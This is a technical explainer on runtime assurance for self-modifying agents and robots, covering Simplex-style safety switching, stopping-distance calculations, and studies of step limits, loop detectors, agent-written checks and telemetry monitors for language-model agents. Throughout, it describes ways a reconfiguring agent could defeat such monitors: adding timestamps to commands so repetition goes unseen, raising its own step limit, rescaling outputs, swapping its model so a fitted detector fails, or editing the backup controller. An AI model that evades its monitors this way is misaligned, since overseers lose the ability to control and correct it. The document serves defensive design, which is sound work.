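A state is safe if no harm has occurred in it. For the warehouse robot, the safe states include every combination of position and speed in which it isn't touching a shelf, even when it is 10 cm from a shelf at full speed and nothing can prevent a collision. The decision module therefore needs a smaller set, containing only the states from which the backup controller can still keep the robot safe.

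Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this recoverable set R as the largest set of states that satisfies two conditions:

s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅

Here s is the current state, β(s) is the command the backup gives in that state, f calculates the state one time step later, and U is the set of unsafe states. In words, R contains no unsafe state, and the robot never leaves R while the backup is in control.

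The switching rule is to accept a command u only if every state the robot could reach before the next chance to switch is recoverable:

Reach(s, u) ⊆ R

If the model gives exactly one next state for each command, the decision module can simulate a single step. If friction or load may vary, it has to calculate the full range of possible next states. A method that needs very little computation is to shrink R in advance by the most the state can change in one step, and then check only whether the robot is inside the smaller set. However, this method switches to the backup for some harmless commands.

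The robot starts in R, the set of recoverable states. If the decision module accepts a command, the robot will still be in R at the next check. If it rejects the command, the backup controller takes over and keeps the robot in R. Since R contains no unsafe states, the robot is guaranteed never to reach one.

As with the monitors derived from proofs in the previous section, this guarantee doesn't depend on the learned controller's weights. An agent can retrain its network, rewrite its planner or load a different model between two checks, because the decision module examines each command regardless of how the agent calculated it. The guarantee does depend on the model f, the measured state s, the time between checks and the backup β, and a reconfiguration can affect all four.

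### How far the robot needs to stop

Suppose a heavier version of the warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Its backup controller simply applies the brakes. Let v be the speed, a the deceleration, and t the delay from the last moment at which the decision module could have rejected a command until the brakes take hold. If the speed stays constant during the delay, the robot needs a distance of

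d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With t = 0.35 s, it covers 0.7 m before the brakes take hold and another 1.0 m while braking, or 1.7 m in all. The decision module must therefore reject any command that would leave it less than 1.7 m from the nearest obstacle at full speed.

The assumption of constant speed is reasonable if a separate component caps the speed at 2 m/s. Without a cap, the learned controller could keep accelerating during the delay. At 1 m/s², the speed would reach 2.35 m/s and the stopping distance would be about 2.14 m.

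Now suppose the agent raises its own maximum load, and the new load halves the deceleration to 1 m/s². The robot now needs 2.7 m to stop, but the decision module still uses the old model and waits until the shelf is 1.7 m away. The robot covers 0.7 m during the delay, which leaves 1.0 m for braking when it needs 2.0 m. It hits the shelf at about 1.4 m/s, even though every component has worked as designed.

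| Situation | Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 2 m/s | 0.35 s | 2 m/s² | 1.70 m |
| Heavier load | 2 m/s | 0.35 s | 1 m/s² | 2.70 m |
| Heavier load, lower speed cap | 1.5 m/s | 0.35 s | 1 m/s² | 1.65 m |
| Original load, slower checks | 2 m/s | 0.48 s | 2 m/s² | 1.96 m |

A lower speed cap would have made the old limit safe for the new load if the component applying the cap had weighed the load itself.

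### Two machines with neural networks

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex around neural networks on two real machines. On each machine, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines) keeps the network on one side and the monitor, the backup controller and the connection to the motors on the other.

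The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole upright. The monitor calculates an instability index that is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup controller takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control once the index falls below 0.1. The monitor can also trigger the backup when a command from the network is late. In one run, a push sent the pole towards instability under the network's control, and the backup steadied it before returning control to the network.

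The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor at up to 3 m/s. Its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, scans the surroundings ten times a second. As obstacles get closer, the backup controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover. After a stop, a person has to approve any further driving by the network. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the 100 ms scanning period.

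In another test, the team simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. A faulty self-edit might have a similar effect. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never trained at such speeds, but the limits slowed it near the walls and it finished the course. These are individual runs, so they show that the design can work on real hardware, but not how often it would fail.

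### When an assumption no longer holds

In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) consider a cart whose damaged wheels have more friction than before. The recoverable set that engineers calculated for the intact cart may then be wrong, even if the software has no faults. They add a monitor that estimates how far the cart's motion departs from the physical model. The backup takes over when this estimate exceeds a threshold, even if the cart seems to be well inside its recoverable set. The estimate doesn't depend on the quality of the learned controller's commands, so a bad reconfiguration can't distort it by producing poor commands.

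For the warehouse robot, such a monitor might notice the heavy load as the robot pulls away, because the same motor force produces less acceleration. It would not notice worn brakes until the robot braked. A short test stop at low speed after each change of load would reveal both. Wang and colleagues' method also requires a backup controller that can control the changed robot, and they assume known limits on how far the robot can depart from the model and how quickly one physical failure can follow another. An agent that keeps finding new uses for a robot may well exceed limits that engineers set for wear and damage.

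The set of unsafe states can change too. If someone leaves a pallet in an aisle that the stored map lists as empty, a position that used to be recoverable no longer is. A decision module that relies on a fixed map will miss this, but one that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle can account for it.

The decision module can only check the state that its sensors measure. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the complete state, and Wang and colleagues exclude sensor failures from their guarantee. A known measurement error is easy to allow for by raising the limit. If the robot's distance readings can be 20 cm too long, the limit rises from 1.7 m to 1.9 m. But if a sensor freezes at 5 m, the rule fails because the reading stays above the limit however short the real distance becomes.

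Nesti and colleagues connect the LiDAR directly to the protected side, so the learned controller can't alter the readings on their way to the monitor. But the software that prepares the readings relies on the rover's height and behavior staying the same. It discards everything above 0.5 m, the rover's height, and measures distances only straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side, because the rover never reverses. An agent that learned to drive backwards, or picked up a crate that made it 0.8 m tall, would move through space that the monitor doesn't check.

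The rover's side limits have a subtler weakness, because their safety depends on a property of the learned controller, which Simplex is supposed to avoid. The corridor is only about 2 m wide, and limits large enough for the worst case would have caused many needless stops, so Nesti and colleagues made them smaller. They argue that the smaller limits are safe because the network's last layer cannot output more than 1 m/s. An agent that rescaled its own output would invalidate this argument, as the simulated attack did, although the rover happened to get through that run.

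A decision module that runs inside the agent's control loop checks only once per cycle. If the agent starts planning more deeply and its cycle grows from 50 to 180 ms, the switching delay t grows by 130 ms. The robot then needs 1.96 m to stop, which is 26 cm more than a 1.7 m limit allows. Running the module on a separate timer avoids this, as with the water tank's monitor.

The module must also predict the state far enough ahead. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for their pendulum requires predicting the state one step later, but their monitor checks only the present state. They left out the prediction because timing was tight and their estimated recoverable set is much smaller than the true one, and they never observed a failure caused by the omission. This is decent evidence that the omission is safe for the network they tested, but weaker evidence for an agent that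 changes itself, because a later version might give a more extreme command than any in the tests.

Over 10,000 samples, the longest round trip through the network took 3.98 ms, just under the 4 ms control period. An agent that enlarged its network even slightly could start missing the deadline. The backup would keep the pendulum upright, but the learned controller would contribute less and less.

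**A backup that the agent cannot change.** An agent with write access to the backup controller could delete the braking command while shortening its code. Even if the decision module then switched to the backup in time, the backup would not brake. A separate processor or a hypervisor can prevent such edits, but only if the learned controller has no other route to the motors. ("What independence from the agent requires" covers shared power supplies and other hidden connections.) The agent must also leave the backup enough resources to work. A drone whose backup lands at the nearest safe site needs enough charge to get there, so the decision module must also check the remaining charge.

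### Checking the backup's plan during the run

It is easy to verify a controller that only applies the brakes. A backup that has to steer several aircraft away from one another is much harder to prove correct. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore replace the proof of the backup with checks during the run. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery.) At each step:

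1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds a series of further commands that should bring the system to lasting safety, such as a standstill.
3. The decision module uses a model to check the whole plan. The plan must be safe at every step, and remain safe if its last command repeats forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
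5. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

For the warehouse robot, each plan might be "drive on for 50 ms, then brake to a stop". While the way is clear, every new plan passes the module's check and the robot keeps driving. When a new plan fails, the robot carries out the braking part of the previous plan, which has already passed.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. A self-modifying agent could therefore be free to change even the program that writes the backup plans. If it broke that program, the decision module would reject every new plan and the robot would brake to a stop. The agent still must not be able to change the decision module, its model or the stored plan.

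In their main test, simulated F-16 aircraft flew from the edge of a circle towards its centre, where they would have collided if they had stayed on course. For the backup, the team used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and adapted them from pairs of aircraft to larger groups. The decision module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 ft (457 m) apart.

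| Aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 ft |

When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, the aircraft came within 500 ft of each other, the distance that defines a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex, the same networks never led to a separation below 1,500 ft, because the decision module rejected the plans that contained their errors.

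The team obtained similar results in a simulation of 12 small robots that crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected ten plans, all the robots reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724, above the permitted minimum of 1.7.

Both tests were simulations, and the decision module had an accurate model of the machines. If an agent changed the aircraft's weight, the module would need a new model, as it did for the robot's heavier load. Computing time is also a constraint. On a laptop, the simulation ran at 55 times real speed for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, the 2 s between decisions would cover only about 7 s of flight, enough for a turn of about 22 degrees at the sharpest rate the networks can request. Without faster or parallel computing, checks in a real system would often run out of time, and the aircraft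 would have to rely on old plans, which would keep them safe but might leave them circling for a long time.

### Giving control back

The usual objection to such limits is that they needlessly reduce performance. A decision module designed for the worst friction and the slowest brakes will often reject harmless commands. In the original Simplex design, a controller whose command was rejected also stayed off until a person re-enabled it. If the warehouse robot stops for good after one doubtful command, its operators will be tempted to loosen the limit.

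Phan and colleagues address this in the Neural Simplex Architecture, which returns control to the learned controller automatically. Switching back requires a stricter condition than the absence of the one that triggered the backup. Suppose the robot's backup took over whenever an obstacle was within 1.7 m and gave control back at 1.71 m. The learned controller might drive forward and immediately trigger the backup again, and the robot would keep switching between the two.

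Phan and colleagues simulate a rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup must take over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five steps. In other cases, they simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control if it would not trigger another switch. An agent that changes its weights after such a simulation may behave differently than predicted, but this can only cause an additional switch, because safety still depends on the check of each command.

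The learned controller also retrains while the backup is driving. It keeps proposing commands, which have no effect on the rover, and a simulation calculates where each would have led. Commands that would have led to an unrecoverable state receive a large penalty. This retraining reconfigures the controller while it is in service, and the guarantee covers the change without a new proof.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs and drove for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 s, in those runs. If the 10,000 runs averaged about 140 steps, as runs did in a separate test, the backup was in control for around 5% of the total time. Reverse switching mattered in the 456 runs because the backup picks a safe direction at random and would have reached the target only by luck.

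Phan and colleagues then tested the learned controller without a backup on 1,000 runs:

| Result of 1,000 rover runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates in service | After 3 million further ordinary training steps instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the backup | 100 | 8 | 78 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 | 879 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 | 43 |

Retraining in service was efficient because it concentrated on situations near the switching limit, where the controller made its mistakes. The 12 obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the gains would probably be smaller in a warehouse where people keep moving the pallets.

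The second study simulated an artificial pancreas, which measures the blood sugar of a patient with type 1 diabetes and delivers insulin. The study began with a deliberately undertrained learned controller. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. In a test of 1,000 runs without a backup, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

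The choice of training data turned out to matter a great deal. In a preliminary experiment with a simulated pole on a cart, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers by replacing each unrecoverable command with a safe one and teaching them only with the replacement. These controllers went on to produce unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that received a penalty for their own bad commands produced none. An agent that keeps learning behind an output limit can therefore come to depend on it, because the limit hides the consequences of its mistakes. (How continued training affects a monitor's coverage is a subject of "What independence from the agent requires".)

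Automatic return to the learned controller also needs a limit. If a damaged configuration triggers the backup every few seconds, the robot may avoid collisions but will never complete a delivery. As with repeated restarts, a fixed rule could count the switches and, after too many in a short time, keep the backup in control until a person approves the learned controller again. The count also helps evaluate new configurations. If it rises from two a day to forty after a reconfiguration, the new configuration is probably worse, even though the backup has prevented any harm.

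### Tasks without a safe fallback

Simplex works best for machines that can stop. Mehmood and colleagues give the examples of a car that pulls over and a drone that flies to the nearest emergency landing site. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so their safe plan for a group of aircraft is to fly in circles that don't intersect until people can intervene. In the model, the aircraft can circle safely forever, but real aircraft run out of fuel.

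The artificial pancreas is a harder case because its backup can only switch off the insulin pump and can't remove insulin the patient has already received. The decision module therefore has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. The study's recoverable set also accounts only for low blood sugar. A patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, so once the pump is off, something else has to take over before blood sugar rises too high.

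Software tasks can fit the pattern if a simple program can check the result. For example, a small checker can verify that a sorting program's output contains the same items as its input, in the right order. If it doesn't, a slow but proven sorting method can redo the job. In a doctoral thesis, Crenshaw (2008) argues that Simplex is a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

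Most of what a language-model agent does lacks one or more of the parts this method requires. Suppose a coding agent is converting the records in a company's live database. Nobody has an equation that predicts how each command will affect the company's customers, so the decision module can't calculate which states are reachable. There may also be no precise description of an unsafe state. Stopping is not always safe either, because an agent that halts halfway leaves half the records in a format that the other programs can't read.

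The designer can create a fallback by having the agent work on a copy of the database, which operators can discard if something goes wrong (see "Testing a change before it is kept, and undoing it afterwards"). This doesn't work for actions that take effect outside the system, such as emailing a customer. Nobody can reliably take back a sent email, and no small verified program can determine whether its contents will do harm. The remaining fallback is to hold the email until a person has read it, which is acceptable as long as the delay does no damage.

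## Outcome checks on agents that rewrite their own programs

The effects of a language-model agent's commands are hard to predict, so its monitors mostly examine what it has already done. Some count its steps or search its recent actions for repetition. Others measure how often it succeeds or compare records of its work with those of normal runs. Each depends on an assumption about how a properly working agent behaves.

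### Limits on steps and tokens

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, runs an agent as a graph. Each node does some work, such as calling a model or a tool, and the edges determine which node runs next. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, nodes that run one after another use separate "super-steps", while nodes that run in parallel share one.

A recursion limit caps the number of steps in a run. LangGraph raises an error if the graph reaches this limit before it meets a stop condition. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an infinite loop as the usual cause, such as two nodes that keep passing control to each other, but notes that a complex graph can reach the limit without any fault.

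*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) gives the default step limit as 25. An agent that alternates between a model call and a tool call gets 12 full rounds. If it rewrites its graph to add a review after every tool call, each round takes three steps and it gets only 8. A task that needs 10 rounds then ends in an error, even if the review improves the agent's work. The limit also does little to contain costs, because an agent can start 100 tool calls in parallel in a single step.

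A token budget limits costs more directly, because providers charge by the token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). Khan and Khan mention that another framework, AutoGen, can end a run after a set number of messages or tokens. The budget has to exceed what the longest normal task needs. If an agent switches to a model that uses twice as many tokens to reason, a budget that was generous before the switch may cut off ordinary work.

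LangChain advises developers to pass in a higher limit, such as 1,000, for complex graphs. An agent that edits its own code could easily raise the limit in the same way when it is actually stuck in a loop, so the agent must not be able to change this limit, just as it must not be able to change a watchdog's.

Stopping a run abruptly can also lose useful work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, a developer called nirgi reports that the caller doesn't get partial results back after a recursion-limit error. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a remedy in which the graph checks how many steps remain and finishes early when only two are left.

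### Repeated actions

A monitor that looks for repetition can stop a loop well before the agent exhausts its budget. The coding-agent framework OpenHands includes one and switches it on by default. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* lists five patterns that it looks for in everything since the user's last message:

| Pattern | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| The same action produces the same result | 4 |
| The same action produces an error | 3 |
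| The agent sends messages without user input or meaningful progress | 3 in a row |
| Two pairs of action and result alternate | 6 cycles |
| The conversation exceeds the length the model can read | Repeated errors, no number given |

The detector can halt the run when it finds one of these. It compares actions by tool, content and the agent's stated thought, and ignores differences in ID numbers.

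A healthy agent can match the first pattern if it waits for a long compilation by running the same status command every minute and gets the same answer four times. A stuck agent can avoid a match if it has edited its tools to add the current time to every command, perhaps to make its logs easier to read. No two commands are then identical, so the detector finds no repetition however long the agent is stuck.

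OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection* describes a similar rule with the same weakness. The rule counts a repeat only if the model received the result before making the same call again, so five identical calls in one turn count once. Using other tools in between doesn't reset the count, but changing the inputs does. Neither rule would have caught the model in the earlier example, which read file after file and wrote nothing, because every call named a different file. Khan and Khan point out that an agent can also return to the same idea in new words, which rules of this kind cannot detect.

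### Five tasks and four detectors

None of these rules checks whether the agent achieves anything. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) compares monitors that do. In the study, an agent writes a program that carries out a task without calling a model at every step. The agent runs the program, studies its failures, revises the code, tests the revision, and keeps it if it performs better. Afterwards the program runs alone, and the agent returns only if an alarm goes off.

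Cao and colleagues froze the finished programs and changed their environment. The study therefore tests checks that agents write during self-improvement, but not failures caused by a reconfiguration.

Three of the five tasks were games: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, and the survival game Craftax. In Seaquest, the program steers a submarine that rescues divers. In the fourth task, service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers so that a simulated online service meets its targets. In the fifth, AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from the data of several apps. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the programs for the main results, and parts of the study were repeated with six other models.

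Let J⁰ be a program's average score over ten episodes in the original environment and J⁻ its average in the changed one. The program has failed if it keeps less than half of its performance:

J⁻ < ½ J⁰

A program that used to complete two rescues per episode fails if it now completes fewer than one. In AppWorld, a day counts as a success only if the whole report is correct. Most of the changes came from separate sessions that had not been shown the programs, and the team kept only changes that left the task possible.

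The team gave the same records to four detectors:

- **The program's own checks.** The instructions told the agent to state what each rule of its program relies on and to add a check that runs at every step. A check can return "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. It raises an alarm after at least three contradictions, if they outnumber the confirmations. In AppWorld, one contradiction is enough.
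- **The outcome rule.** It raises an alarm when an episode's success count falls below half of the program's average in 20 normal episodes.
- **The general monitor.** It uses 20 normal episodes to find the usual ranges of many recorded quantities, such as how often each kind of object appears or vanishes within 500 steps. It raises an alarm when a quantity leaves its range, or when successes fall below a floor.
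- **The monitor on request.** After the agent has finished its program, the team asks it, or a fresh session of the same model, to write a monitor.

The outcome rule and the general monitor use thresholds measured once and then frozen, so they are borderline cases of non-learned monitors.

### Misses and needless alarms

A detector misses a failure if it raises an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes. An alarm is needless if the program works despite the change. The table shows the rates of missed failures and needless alarms for programs written by Codex that contained their own checks.

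| Task | Failures | Own checks: misses | Outcome rule: misses | General monitor: misses | Own checks: needless | Outcome rule: needless | General monitor: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% | 0% | Not available | 40% |
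| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 32% | 7% | 100% |

The outcome rule did best overall in the first three tasks, although it consists of a single comparison. The general monitor also missed few failures there, but it reacts to any change, whether or not it is harmful. In Craftax it raised alarms on 68% of days without any change, so its perfect detection rate there has little value. The on-request monitor missed 25% of Seaquest failures and raised false alarms on 8% of the working programs.

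Like Codex, other models wrote poor checks. Programs by six other models missed 65% of their own failures in service autoscaling, and programs by three open models missed 82% in AppWorld. More rounds of improvement helped only partly, with the share of failures missed falling from 95% to 79% and then to 64% over three generations of the autoscaling programs.

A more sensitive threshold doesn't solve the problem either. In Seaquest, raising an alarm at the first contradiction would cut misses to 11%, but it would also raise alarms in 79% of episodes in which nothing had changed. Contradictions also occur in normal play, so counting them doesn't separate healthy runs from failing ones.

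The exact percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, 5 of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the full set. Cao and colleagues pooled all programs with checks and allowed for this concentration. Only AppWorld's range, 73 to 93%, was then entirely above 50%, while Kangaroo's ran from 8 to 100%. It is fairly safe to conclude that such checks miss many failures, but not that they usually miss more than half.

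The misses matter because the agents could have fixed most of these failures. When the team called Codex without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in a second set of Seaquest tests, all 37 in service autoscaling, and all 55 in AppWorld.

### A check that never gives a verdict

In one of the Seaquest programs, a correct check can miss a complete failure. The program pursues divers and checks that touching a visible diver adds one to the number on board, as long as there is room. The check produces a result only when the submarine touches the diver it is pursuing, so it reports no failure if the submarine never reaches one.

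In the changed game, divers near the submarine turn and swim away from it. The submarine keeps chasing them and never reaches one, so the check gives no verdict in any of the ten episodes. The program's other checks cover steering and oxygen, which work as before. Rescues fall from 3.6 per episode to zero, but none of the program's own checks raises an alarm. The general monitor raises an alarm in all ten episodes, because the number of divers on board changes less often than normal.

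The check has the form "if A happens, B follows", so it can't be contradicted now that A has stopped happening. The robot's five-second rule had the same weakness. Designers can guard against this by also monitoring how often each check is confirmed. Cao and colleagues tried this with ranges taken from 20 normal Seaquest episodes and then frozen. Using ranges for contradictions alone missed 61% of failures and raised alarms in 3% of unchanged episodes. Adding ranges for confirmations reduced the misses to 15%, with alarms in 4% of unchanged episodes.

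Those settings were chosen on the same data used to test them, which makes the result look better than it should. With the settings unchanged, the rule missed 11 to 20% of failures for other Codex programs in three tasks, but 48% for the six other models in autoscaling.

The checks also examined too few statistics and missed signs of failure that were already in the programs' records. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics from those records, while keeping each program fixed, cut the misses to 4% in Seaquest and in service autoscaling, and to 15% in Kangaroo.

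### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions did not explain that the program would later run alone, so Cao and colleagues gave 16 new Codex sessions an extra paragraph explaining that only a broken check could call the agent back. The resulting programs missed 6% of their failures, compared with 69% for 16 new programs written with the standard instructions. They raised alarms in 10% of unchanged episodes, compared with 6% for the programs written with the standard instructions.

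All 16 of these programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which is in effect a watchdog timer on success. None of the standard programs had this check. Without it, the informed programs would have missed 70%. Codex's other checks were no better than before.

In AppWorld, the miss rate fell from 95% to 0%. The programs had no success count, so they compared the results of independent calls to the same service. For example, they checked that a filtered list matched what they got by filtering the full list themselves. The team had predicted in writing that Codex would still miss many failures in both tasks, but was wrong about both.

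The paragraph did little for three open models in AppWorld. Qwen3.8-27B missed 84% of its failures with it and 94% without it. Gemma-4-31B missed 100% with it and 86% without it. Mistral-Medium-3.5 missed 87% with it and 51% without it, but the 51% figure is misleading because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day.

A request for more checks needs to come with a limit on false alarms. When told to write Seaquest monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, Codex produced monitors that missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

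### The cost of silence over ten days

A missed failure does harm for as long as the program runs. To measure this, Cao and colleagues combined recorded episodes into ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. An alarm could trigger one repair session, and the repaired program ran from the next day. A value of 1 means the deployment achieved as much as the original program would have without any change.

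| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling | AppWorld, standard instructions | AppWorld, purpose explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Monitor on request | 0.79 | 0.83 | Not tested | Not tested |
| General monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

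The program's own checks added almost nothing in AppWorld under the standard instructions, since three good days out of ten give a value of about 0.3. A perfect repair agent triggered only by those checks would have gained just 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in autoscaling. A rule that raised an alarm when a day's success fell below half that of the preceding days reached 0.82 in both tasks.

The Seaquest figures are partly a result of the one-session limit. In 24 of 61 failing deployments, the program's own checks used up the session on a false alarm before anything had changed. If these false alarms had not used up the session, the value would have been 0.60 instead of 0.46.

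In autoscaling, the team could also include changes that did no harm. With these included, the general monitor opened a session in 83% of deployments, and the system's own checks did so in 42%. The general monitor was still the better choice as long as the loss from one session was less than the value of 3.7 days of successful work.

A language model was a poor substitute for these rules. The team had GLM-5.2 read daily summaries of the autoscaling service and report whether anything had changed. It reported a change too early in 57% of the failing deployments, and the value was only 0.55.

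### When the program changes instead of the environment

The general monitor's ranges describe one version of the program, so they may no longer fit once the agent edits it. The monitor raised alarms on more than half of the programs that handled a harmless change in their environment, so it would probably also raise an alarm after a harmless edit. An operator could collect 20 normal runs of each new version and calculate new ranges, but if that version is already defective, the new ranges will include its defective behavior.

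The outcome rule needs less adjustment, but its floor can become too low. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers 60 boxes an hour and the monitor raises an alarm below 30. The robot then finds better routes and delivers 100. If a later edit to its program cuts this to 45, the robot has failed by the study's definition, but the monitor raises no alarm. The operator could raise the floor after each lasting improvement and require a person's approval to lower it. The count should come from the scanner at the packing station, for the same reason as with progress counters.

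An outcome rule is also slow. If the monitor counts boxes by the clock hour and the robot stops just after its thirtieth delivery, that hour still passes the check, and the alarm comes at the end of the next one, 90 minutes after the failure. A count over the most recent 60 minutes, updated every minute, cuts the delay to about 31 minutes. That delay is acceptable for slow deliveries but far too long to prevent a collision, so the robot still needs its watchdog timer and a test of each edit before use (see "Testing a change before it is kept, and undoing it afterwards").

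### Alarms from step-by-step telemetry

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for problems during a run instead of waiting for its outcome. The monitor reads measurements from each of the agent's steps, including a numerical summary of its text, the model's uncertainty about its words, the type of action, the delay and any errors. Reading and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

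The main detector is fitted to data. It uses an echo-state network, a network with fixed random connections in which only the output layer learns. From healthy runs, the output layer learns to predict the telemetry of the next step. The monitor then adds up its surprise with a method called CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ measures how far the prediction was off at step t, compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If κ is 0.5 and zₜ is 0.8 at every step, the sum grows by 0.3 per step and passes a threshold of 3 at the eleventh step. Small deviations can therefore cause an alarm if they persist. The designer sets the threshold so that a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, would exceed it.

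A second detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a step's numbers are from the healthy average, adjusted for how those numbers usually vary together. It is also fitted to healthy runs, but it scores each step on its own. A hybrid combines the two detectors using weights fitted to labelled failures, which makes it the least like a fixed rule.

Dubey inserted failures into the runs of live agents and measured the main detector's performance on nine collections of runs:

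| Inserted failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48 to 100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17 to 100% |
| An abrupt change of goal | 66 to 86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed data | 5 to 50% |
| The wrong document | 0 to 20% |

The detector works best when a failure changes the agent's behaviour. An agent that receives the wrong document may behave exactly as it would with the right one. In a larger pooled test, adding measurements of the content of tool results raised detection of such corrupted content from 27% to 58%. Every detector that relied on surprise at individual steps missed slow changes in the agent's goal.

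Dubey's most useful result for self-modifying agents is that the detector failed when the model changed. Dubey calibrated it on an agent running on Qwen 2.5 and then applied it to the same tasks with Llama 3.1, where it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. The probability that it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a healthy one was 0.527, barely better than chance. Recalibrating on Llama's own runs raised that probability to 0.885. An agent that replaces its own model, as the Qwen agent in Irregular's test did, could therefore make such a monitor useless without altering it.

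Fixed checks were much less affected by the same change. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from its tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. On the original model, the two together caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The fitted detector caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms on the same runs. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting these failures, so 120 later runs are a fairer test. Without further changes, the checks caught 93% of failures in those runs and raised no false alarms.

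On Llama 3.1, the unchanged totals check caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 healthy runs. Ten runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since even a monitor with a true rate of 25% would raise none in ten runs about 6% of the time. The checks also depend on the task. If an agent learned to replace two required calls with one that returned the same data, the second check would reject correct work.

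An even simpler check tests whether the last step is empty or contains only a tool call. It caught all seven runs in which the agent had silently given up. Another tests whether a tool's result has a format that the tool can produce. It raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases with corrupted data, nearly always within one step.

Dubey also used the alarms to repair runs, returning each one to its last fact-gathering step and telling the agent which check had failed. The agent recovered from 45% of failures this way, compared with 16% when it simply tried again. The tasks were simple and used simulated tools, so detection and recovery rates may be lower in ordinary use.

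### Outcomes that nobody can observe in time

An outcome rule needs an observable outcome to compare with its floor. One of the AppWorld changes swapped the sender and receiver in a payment app's transaction lists. A program that relies on these lists can still fill in every field of its report but name the wrong people. The program cannot observe whether the report is correct, so it has no success count that could fall below the floor.

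Cao and colleagues state the limit on all such monitors as an inequality. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the monitor's records in healthy runs and P₁ their distribution in failing runs. Then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P₁, P₀)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If TV is 0.10 and the designer accepts false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, no rule can detect more than 15% of failures. If the records have the same distribution in healthy and failed runs, TV is 0 and the monitor can do no better than raise alarms at random. It would need additional evidence to improve on that.

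The informed Codex programs obtained such evidence by comparing transaction lists with the detailed records of the same transactions. This works only while at least one of the two sources is correct. If an agent rewrites a function that reads both, a mistake in that function can corrupt both results in the same way, so they will still agree.

Dubey describes the same limit for plausible but wrong numbers. If a tool returns a price of 48 instead of 84, the agent can still add up the prices correctly and pass the totals check. Only an outside reference, such as the supplier's invoice, can reveal the mistake.

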